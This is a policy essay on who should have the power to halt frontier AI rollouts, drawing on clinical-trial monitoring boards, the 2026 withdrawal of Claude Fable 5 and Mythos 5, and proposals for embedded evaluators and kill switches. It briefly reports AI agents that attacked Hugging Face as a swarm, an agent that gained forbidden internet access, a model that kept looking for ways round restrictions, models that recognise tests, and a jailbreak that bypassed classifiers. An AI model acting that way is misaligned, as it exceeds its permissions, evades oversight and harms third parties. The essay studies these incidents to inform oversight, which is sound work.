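Amodei proposes embedded evaluators so that outsiders can check such judgments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow down, for two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved as a swarm that would have been catastrophic had it been more capable. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would be worth having.

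The essay, published in September 2026, proposes three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having a third party confirm it, rather than as halting training.

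Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. In these respects they are better placed than a trial's monitoring board, which sees what is in its reports and normally gives its advice in private, but Amodei gives them no power to stop anything.

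Publication can pressure a company, though perhaps not enough. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside assessors cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Bogen would add agreed standards of measurement, a way to report failed checks to the relevant people outside the company, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. Otherwise the evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

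Part of this promise has since been put into practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit such evaluators. The essay also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Under such a law, a company would no longer be free to decide when to slow down.

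The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a parallel and less demanding scheme. Companies signed its voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

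An internal team can stop a release only if the company gives it the authority, which the company can take back. An auditor can find that a control has failed, but the finding would halt a rollout only if the company promised to obey it or a regulator enforced it, and so far there is no sign of either. The January standards could change this, though they would still depend on a voluntary agreement.

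### Promises a company can withdraw

Anthropic's promise to pause training was one of the four strongest in the December 2025 assessment, but the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause about two months later, in February 2026. Critics cite that decision in a public statement calling the company unsafe, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A clinical trial's sponsor cannot easily drop a stopping rule, because it needs an ethics committee's approval to change one.

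Decisions not to stop are even harder to examine. The public learned of it when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but if a company sees a worrying result, argues about it internally and releases the model anyway, the public may never learn about the argument. A list of announced halts cannot show how reliably developers stop, because nobody knows how many times they should have stopped. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the missing information if they see the discussions as well as the test scores and remain free to publish. This is probably the best reason to want embedded evaluators even if they have no veto.

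Developers reply that a company achieves little by pausing alone, because its customers go to a rival whose model may be just as dangerous. This reasoning was already in the frameworks that SaferAI assessed. Under Anthropic's framework, if a competitor had developed a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own addition to the risk would be small. OpenAI's had a similar clause. If several companies reason this way, each can cite the others to justify lowering its standards, and standards can fall at all of them.

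Amodei argues, more hopefully, that a careful company at the front of the field can influence its rivals, because good researchers prefer to work there and rivals then copy its practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. A company that paused would lose some of this influence, and authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first, so Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Amodei also says "we would stop" if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, but only Anthropic would know when that had happened.

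The reply is weaker for a single release than for a long halt to training. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for anyone else, and had a successor on the market within two months. For a halt of a year or more, the reply counts against leaving the decision with developers. If a company cannot afford to stop while its rivals continue, its record of stopping when it had little to lose is little evidence of what it would do when stopping could ruin it. Amodei proposes that the companies slow down together, which the September essay concedes is in some respects legally difficult without government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have endorsed the plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown, and one large company's refusal is enough to give the others a reason to carry on.

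## The case for giving government the power to halt

The main argument for giving government the power to halt a rollout is that a law would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed with it. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, the White House Accord is voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitments to pause.

The other argument is that many of the people at risk are not the developer's customers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face had to fend off OpenAI's agents without knowing who had sent them, and how OpenAI took another four days to work out that the agents were its own. Hugging Face could defend its servers, but it had no authority over the test that produced the attack. A monitoring board appointed by OpenAI would have answered to OpenAI, whereas a government also answers to bystanders, at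 least in principle, through elections and the courts.

Governments have long used such powers in other industries. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, cites Congress's 1893 requirement that interstate railroads fit continuous brakes, and discusses how regulators came to ground aircraft. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised California on AI, complains that the cafeteria at a leading AI developer gets more oversight than its models. The article also quotes California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, as saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

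### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to take two models away from people who were already using them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were versions of one Anthropic model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and at reasoning about biology and chemistry. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme it ran with the government. The public got Fable 5, in which classifiers (programs that screen requests) sent questions on the sensitive subjects to a weaker model. Events then moved quickly:

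- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.
- 12 June: At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.
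- 26 June: The New York Times reported that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing the national-security concerns, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported.
- 1 July: Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 had clearance for release to American organisations only.

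CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not formally order a shutdown of the models. But Anthropic had no other way to comply in time, and its customers lost both models for more than two weeks.

The government acted because somebody had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The government published no specific finding, but a bypass might have alarmed officials because the safeguards were most of what separated the public model from Mythos 5, which only chosen defenders could use. If people could get past the safeguards easily, the staged release had failed, because the public had in effect received Mythos 5.

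Anthropic replied on the day of the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could rule out narrow jailbreaks, and argued that if one were enough to recall a model, no developer could release any model.

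Anthropic also said that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm. This is the weakest part of its reply, since a regulator concerned about cyberattacks would want to act before one happened, and trial boards already require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more persuasive, because if people could get the same help from a rival's product, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. The government may have known of something worse than the demonstration Anthropic saw. But the government published no finding, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account, and Anthropic has a lot of money at stake.

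### How the withdrawal compares with stopping a trial

A trial board usually acts on what has happened to participants, such as more deaths in one group than in the other. The trigger in June was a demonstration of what a user might be able to do. This was more like finding a faulty lock on a car than conducting an interim analysis, and it needed no control group. For some dangers this is the only sensible kind of trigger, but somebody still has to decide how serious a fault must be to justify a halt. Trial investigators make that decision in the protocol. The Commerce Department had published no threshold, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could have known beforehand which bypass would lead to a halt. The department has also not published its directive or stated a legal basis for it.

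The handling of the evidence was also unusual. A trial's sponsor does not normally see the results that lead to a stop either, but an independent board has seen them in full. In June there was no independent group between the government and the company, and the company had to work out which report had prompted the government to act.

Drug regulation is a closer comparison than the monitoring board, because the FDA can itself suspend a trial by imposing a clinical hold. An official can do this by telephone, so the procedure can be as fast as the one in June. However, the regulations list the permitted grounds, and the agency must give the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to say whether the trial may resume.

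Anthropic had no such procedure to follow. It got its models back after training a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez thinks this part of the episode went better than the rest because access returned in steps and based on evidence, which laws on stopping AI rarely provide for. Perhaps the government could have asked for the classifier first and left the models in service. That would have been reasonable if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic said, but reckless otherwise.

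Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its dispute with the government was about how the government had used a power that Congress designed for exports.

### What existing law allows

The United States has no law written for this purpose. About a week before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. This disclaimer covers only advance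 permission, but the order does not say who could halt a model after release either. Its firmest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers.

The government has influenced releases even without a statute. In late June, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, then released it about two weeks later. Perez attributes the government's leverage in that case to voluntary testing agreements. As Lawfare's title suggests, a company may find it hard to tell such requests from a licensing system.

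The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly gives authorities the power to withdraw or recall AI systems. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall takes it away from existing customers or disables it. In a clinical trial, the equivalents would be closing enrolment and stopping treatment. The procedure differs for finished AI systems and general-purpose models, which underlie many different products.

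Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives the power to halt an AI system to national market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe goods. If an authority has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. Other member states and the European Commission then normally have three months to object.

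A model like Fable 5 would come under Article 93, which says the Commission "may request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". This wording is milder than Article 79's, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can accept binding commitments to reduce a risk instead of taking further action. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these provisions only from August 2026, a month after Fable 5 came back.

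European authorities must also state the exact grounds for such measures. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act, although in an emergency they can hear the company afterwards. These safeguards would have addressed much of Anthropic's complaint. But they aren't stopping rules, because "necessary and appropriate" is not a measurable threshold, and the Act sets no test that a recalled model must pass to return.

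That gap is common. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, but none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what must be preserved, or when operation may resume. American state laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and do not let officials interrupt anything. The name of a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, illustrates Perez's criticism that lawmakers imagine a button, when the difficulty is deciding who may press it and on what evidence.

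Perez uses an escalator accident to show that even a real stop button is not enough. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Any passer-by could have pressed the marked stop button. Surveillance video shows people walking past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. An official deciding whether to halt an AI model would have far less obvious evidence than those passers-by, and more reason to hesitate.

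Perez, who found no stop in roughly 80% of some 1,200 AI incidents, proposes three legal duties or powers to make stopping possible:

- companies would have to maintain the means to stop an AI agent at every site where somebody could halt it;
- authorities could order an emergency interruption at the level of infrastructure, such as the cloud services on which agents run;
- supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends.

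Perez also wants fallbacks that do not rely on AI, in case the stop fails. Only a government could hold the infrastructure power, because a developer has no authority over another company's data centre.

### California's proposed shutdown power

California has come closest to drafting a power of this kind. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which commissioned advice on strengthening the state's AI laws, including on whether developers should have to build a "kill switch" into leading models and have an outside organisation regularly check that it works. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the idea came from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, which would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown".

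The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. State officials wrote it with advice from four experts: Reich, Alondra Nelson, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. It recommends that developers have verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to a CalMatters article that also ran in Lost Coast Outpost as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

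Letting the state step in only if the developer refuses to stop is sensible, because the developer can act fastest. The weakness is that the state must hear about the problem in time. The report therefore recommends that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. Even 48 hours could be too long for a fast-moving swarm of agents, and a company cannot report a problem it has not noticed.

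Several other recommendations would make the state less dependent on what companies choose to tell it. Independent auditors would test models during training, development and deployment. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical competence. It might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. A complete halt would be the last of several public powers the report proposes, which also include a cap on the use of AI to design its own successors.

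None of this is law yet. Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. They will have to decide what counts as an emergency, how a company can challenge an order and what it must show before it restarts a model. They can draw on the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdown, which Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, has praised.

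### Politics, secrecy, expertise and borders

A government that can halt a model can also use that power against a company it dislikes. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the June controls came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the company had still not been told why when the controls ended. This timing does not show that the directive was a punishment, and the government also asked OpenAI to delay a model that month, which suggests a wider worry about cyberattacks. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch, and nobody has publicly explained the difference. The same suspicion could arise in California, where Newsom is widely expected to run for president, according to CalMatters, and the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack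 in the week the report came out.

A statute could reduce this danger by giving the decision to officials whom the governor or president cannot easily dismiss, and by letting a court review it within days. Both safeguards work only if the government gives its reasons. Some secrecy is defensible, since publishing a working bypass would help attackers, but that does not explain why the government withheld the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the fault, or why it did not state the directive's legal basis. The administration has been just as secretive about its voluntary testing. In November it was refusing to release information on the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

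An independent monitoring board could be useful even if the government kept the power to halt. Its members could examine the secret evidence and say publicly whether it met a published threshold, without describing the technique. That would make it harder for the government to act on a pretext and for a company to dismiss a justified order as a "misunderstanding", the word Anthropic used in June.

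Government can order a halt quickly, despite the common objection that it is too slow to regulate AI. In June it stopped a model three days after release. Expertise is a more serious concern. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but researchers at Amazon apparently found the bypass, and officials then needed more than two weeks to satisfy themselves that the models could return. California is still building its own capacity, and Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 to publish criteria for the organisations that will verify AI models. If legislators pass a shutdown power early that year, officials could hold it for some months before those organisations are ready to advise them.

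A national power also fits poorly with a product that people use worldwide. Export controls regulate who may access a technology, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* treats the directive as an escalation in the American use of them. The law firm advises developers to consider whether they need nationality-based controls. If Anthropic had had such controls, it could have kept both models running for Americans while the alleged fault remained. That would have been an odd way to make a model safe, since an American can misuse a bypass as easily as anyone else. Because Anthropic lacked them, customers in every other country lost the models through a decision by a government they could not vote out.

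California has unusually broad reach for a state because, by its own count, 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are based there. The European Union can keep a foreign model off its market, but people elsewhere could continue using it. A government can order a halt everywhere only if the developer or its computers are within its jurisdiction. The June directive applied to foreign employees in Anthropic's own offices, but it would not have affected an equally capable model that a foreign company built and ran abroad.

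## The case against a standing power to halt

Some people think nobody should have a general power to stop a rollout. They want developers to release models gradually and correct faults as users run into them, leaving the law to deal with particular abuses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for something like this for years. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer asks whether the law should start from a precautionary default, which requires developers to show first that a product is safe, or a "proactionary" one, which lets people try things unless somebody shows a danger. Thierer makes an exception for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat, according to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*.

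### Learning from use

OpenAI calls its version of the idea iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. In a 2025 statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI said it expected a series of steadily more useful systems rather than a sudden leap, so the way to make the next system safe was to "learn from the current system".

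The statistical part of this argument is sound. Suppose a fault hurts one user in 100,000. A group of 1,000 testers has about a 1% chance of running into it. The fault would hurt about ten people among a million users, and about 10,000 among a billion. Hardly any test programme is large enough to find such a fault, but a developer that expands in steps can find it after about ten injuries.

Use also exposes kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it, which OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because each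 action could look harmless by itself. It then restored limited access.

This is equally good evidence for gradual release and for a power to halt. OpenAI contained the problem because few people had the model and the company could withdraw it. It concluded that testing must go with monitoring and "the ability to pause or roll back when needed". Information from one stage is useful for safety only if some result would change the next stage. If nobody can hold back the next stage, staging only slows the launch, and the ten injuries among the first million users only help predict what will happen to everyone else.

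Someone also has to act on what monitors see. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the day its investigators connected its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It later acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access in late May.

In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, adds that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. Experience with one model is a poor guide to a very different one. In the same article, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, supports gradual release and says OpenAI practised it with GPT-2, sharing lessons at each step. But he worries about the burden of proof. OpenAI's 2025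 statement treated its caution over GPT-2 as excessive, and Brundage took this to imply that a company should keep releasing models unless it has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". A written stopping rule would specify how much evidence is enough to stop, which iterative deployment does not.

Barriers to release can also hinder learning. Encode AI, an advocacy group, quotes a speaker who warns that they would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that outside experts can't examine. OpenAI's problems in the summer of 2026 support this warning, since they involved models running inside the company, and a board that could block only public releases would not have prevented any of them.

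### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the fullest alternative to halting. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that regulators can't work out most of AI's risks before people use it. They would invest in resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

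Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so restricting the model either blocks honest users or fails to stop the criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would apply the same approach to biological weapons, for instance by screening orders for dangerous materials.

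The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written in May 2026, argues that a ban on releasing a dangerous ability would delay its spread by a few months at most, because models with downloadable weights are only months behind the best. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. The paper cites the US government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

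A few months could help if defenders used them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept testing before release partly for this reason. A greater difficulty is that much of the resilience they want doesn't exist yet. They concede that governments have invested too little in it and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Until that changes, a halt may be the only protection at short notice.

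The resilience view also works best where people can see a harm and trace its cause, a point Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make by comparing transport with social media. When a vehicle crashes, people can fairly easily tell whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how social media's recommendation algorithms have affected people, and regulators have been slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, where correcting problems after release has a poor record.

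They also accept that regulators could act too late if people adopted AI very quickly for consequential tasks, though they had not seen such rapid adoption in 2025. The use of ChatGPT for health questions may now be such a case. Many of the questions are probably trivial, but a great many people ask them, and correcting mistakes afterwards comes too late for anyone already harmed.

The two oppose "extraordinary" intervention, which they recognise by three features. It restricts people because of harm that officials only anticipate, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June directive against Anthropic had all three features. A monitoring board might have none of them if it stopped a rollout because the model was injuring users, under a rule that a legislature had approved. Much of their argument therefore doesn't apply to a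 board modelled on those in clinical trials, although it does apply to one that acts on a model's abilities alone.

### Benefits that a halt withholds

People injured by a model can complain, but people who go without a useful model rarely know what they missed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. If opponents keep these cars off the road, nobody counts the victims of ordinary crashes among the people harmed by that decision.

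The loss from a halt depends on what people can use in the meantime. Customers lost a tool they had built into their work when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers only went without the model's improvements over GPT-6 Astra for the few weeks until a successor appeared. Holding back the next stage of a release will often cause this smaller kind of loss, but the loss would be larger if the new model could do something important that no existing model could, such as helping to find a treatment.

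Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits people forgo when a policy restricts AI. That is a fair objection to regulators who claim to have weighed those benefits against the harms, but it also means critics can't show that the lost benefits are larger.

A randomised trial does count them. In the AZT trial, the extra HIV infections among babies in the placebo group measured the benefit that group had gone without. An AI board with no control group would hear from injured users and have no matching figure for people who lacked the model. Copying the board without the control group would therefore leave out the part of the design that makes forgone benefits visible. (Whether it is right to expose users while the harm is uncertain is a separate question.)

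### The less careful competitor

Developers argue that pausing alone sends customers to a less careful rival, and the same argument applies to a government-ordered halt. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a blog post by the security company Immersive Labs, applies it to the June withdrawal. Anthropic found that other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do what the bypass had made possible in Fable 5. On this view, removing one company's model just moves demand to models that governments can't recall.

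The argument is convincing when the danger comes from a capability that competitors already offer. It is weaker when the fault is specific to one model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding that model protected the people who would have used it, regardless of what other companies were selling.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars and find evidence that caution can help a company succeed. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety results. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success was causal, but four companies are a small sample, and a crash is easier to notice than bad advice from a chatbot.

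The Cruise case also supports a power to halt, because Cruise fell behind partly because of a regulator's order. That order removed only one company's permission for one use of AI, and its competitors could carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor add older examples such as meatpacking and steamboats, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. If AI is similar, the argument about competitors is a reason to apply a halt to every company with the same fault.

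AI companies have become more willing to slow down together. In September 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has since postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for other companies, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

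A related argument is that people will need much smarter models to defend against other AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls this the strongest reason to keep training such models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

### Whether a board would stop too often

If board members face an inquiry for letting a harmful model through, but nobody blames them for delaying a good one, they have a reason to stop whenever they are in doubt. The economist Milton Friedman made this complaint about the FDA decades ago.

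Suppose a halt would deprive users of 10 units of benefit, and would prevent 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. Halting is then worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 10%. A board that gives the users' loss a tenth of its proper weight will count that loss as 1 unit, and will halt whenever the probability is above 1%.

The developer may have the opposite bias. If it loses the full 10 units from a halt but expects to bear only a fifth of the harm, it will treat the harm as 20 and carry on until the probability of harm passes 50%. The argument is therefore a reason to design the board so that its members also answer for unnecessary halts, rather than a reason to leave the decision with the developer.

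No AI board with this power exists, so there is no direct evidence of how one would behave. Perez's survey of AI incidents and the collapse of Credit Suisse suggest that people in other settings have often stopped too late or not at all. But the US government withdrew Fable 5 on what may have been thin evidence. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) predicts that an agency with the power to approve models would punish companies that politicians dislike. That would be another cause of unnecessary halts.

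A written stopping rule gives some protection against excessive caution as well as against commercial pressure. A member who votes to continue can point out that the results had not crossed the boundary. The rule could also make a halt expire unless the board gives reasons for renewing it, and require the board to publish an estimate of the benefits users lost because of each halt. These estimates would be rough, but they would give the board some reason to consider the people it had kept waiting.

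### Which halts the critics accept

None of these critics rejects every halt. Thierer makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats. Encode AI reports that Thierer also thinks government oversight of releases could violate the First Amendment, which generally forbids officials from requiring permission before someone speaks. That objection mainly concerns approval before release. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval but considers the improvised system of June 2026 worse in some ways. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks, sets clear criteria and limits the regulators' power.

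Narayanan and Kapoor accept halts for particular uses, as with Cruise's licence. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended their framework as correct unless some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In a note that September, he called recursive self-improvement with no human involvement a better target for regulation than thresholds for computing power or harm. Such a rule would narrowly limit how companies develop AI, but it would not help users being injured by an ordinary model. To protect them, a monitoring board would need a harm threshold. In November Kapoor and colleagues wrote that slowing down can provide valuable time, but objected to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

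OpenAI has changed its position most. Its *AI progress and recommendations* had already raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down before the summer's incidents. After the incidents, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wants governments to set those standards but doesn't name a body that would order a stop. Pachocki suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Any of these enforcers would hold a standing power to halt, at least over the development of the most capable models.

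## Which harms could count as grounds for a halt

Whoever can halt a rollout has to decide which harms justify a halt. For a trial board, the protocol specifies the harm, which in the chatbot trial by Salini and colleagues is readmission to hospital. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, from fixing code to talking through a divorce, and no single outcome covers them all. An AI board would have to pick a few harms and write a separate rule for each.

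### What a usable endpoint needs

Two assessors who examine the same case should reach the same verdict. This is easy with a hospital admission and harder with a conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a model's reply to a distressed user was acceptable. Tossing coins would give 50% agreement, so the clinicians were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

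The board also needs a baseline, which is how often the outcome happens anyway. Even a hospital counting a single outcome can be unsure of this. Salini and colleagues plan their trial around a readmission rate of 10.71%, but they expect about 75 readmissions among some 1,296 earlier patients at the same hospital, which is less than 6%. The earlier patients all had the same type of bypass operation, which may explain some of the gap. If the lower rate applies to the trial, there will be far fewer readmissions than planned, and the trial could easily miss a real benefit.

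The data have to arrive while the board can still hold back the next stage, and there must be a plausible reason to blame the model. (Proving that the model caused the harm is a much harder problem.)

Finally, the endpoint should be hard to game. The usual weak point is a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the outcome that matters because it is quicker or easier to measure. Surrogates can mislead even when nobody games them. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors had assumed that suppressing them would save lives, but more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo, and the investigators stopped giving those two. AI adds a further difficulty, because a developer can train a model to do well on whatever the board measures.

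### Six candidates

The table compares six kinds of evidence that a board might use.

| Candidate | Would assessors agree? | Known baseline? | Timely? | Plausible link to the model? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed serious incidents | Mostly, after an investigation | Rarely | Often late | Strong if the logs survive | Partly: a company that doesn't look finds fewer |
| Near misses | Only with a tight definition | No | Yes | Strong | No: staff can stop reporting them |
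| Unauthorised or deceptive behaviour | Fairly well | Earlier models' rates | Yes, before release | Direct | No: a model may recognise the test |
| Dangerous-capability scores | Yes, on a fixed test | Earlier models' scores | Yes, before release | Direct for the ability, indirect for harm | Partly: the developer often picks the test and the threshold |
| Mental-health emergencies among users | Only partly | Poor | Within weeks | Uncertain | No: the count depends on the detector |
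| Employment, trust and other population measures | Yes | Yes | No | Very weak for any one model | Yes |

Population measures do well on several criteria but would be almost useless to a board. National statistics have long baselines and no AI company compiles them, but they change slowly and for many reasons. Survey results are available sooner but are also hard to attribute to a particular cause. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt such people than think they help, but a board could not trace that opinion to one version of one model.

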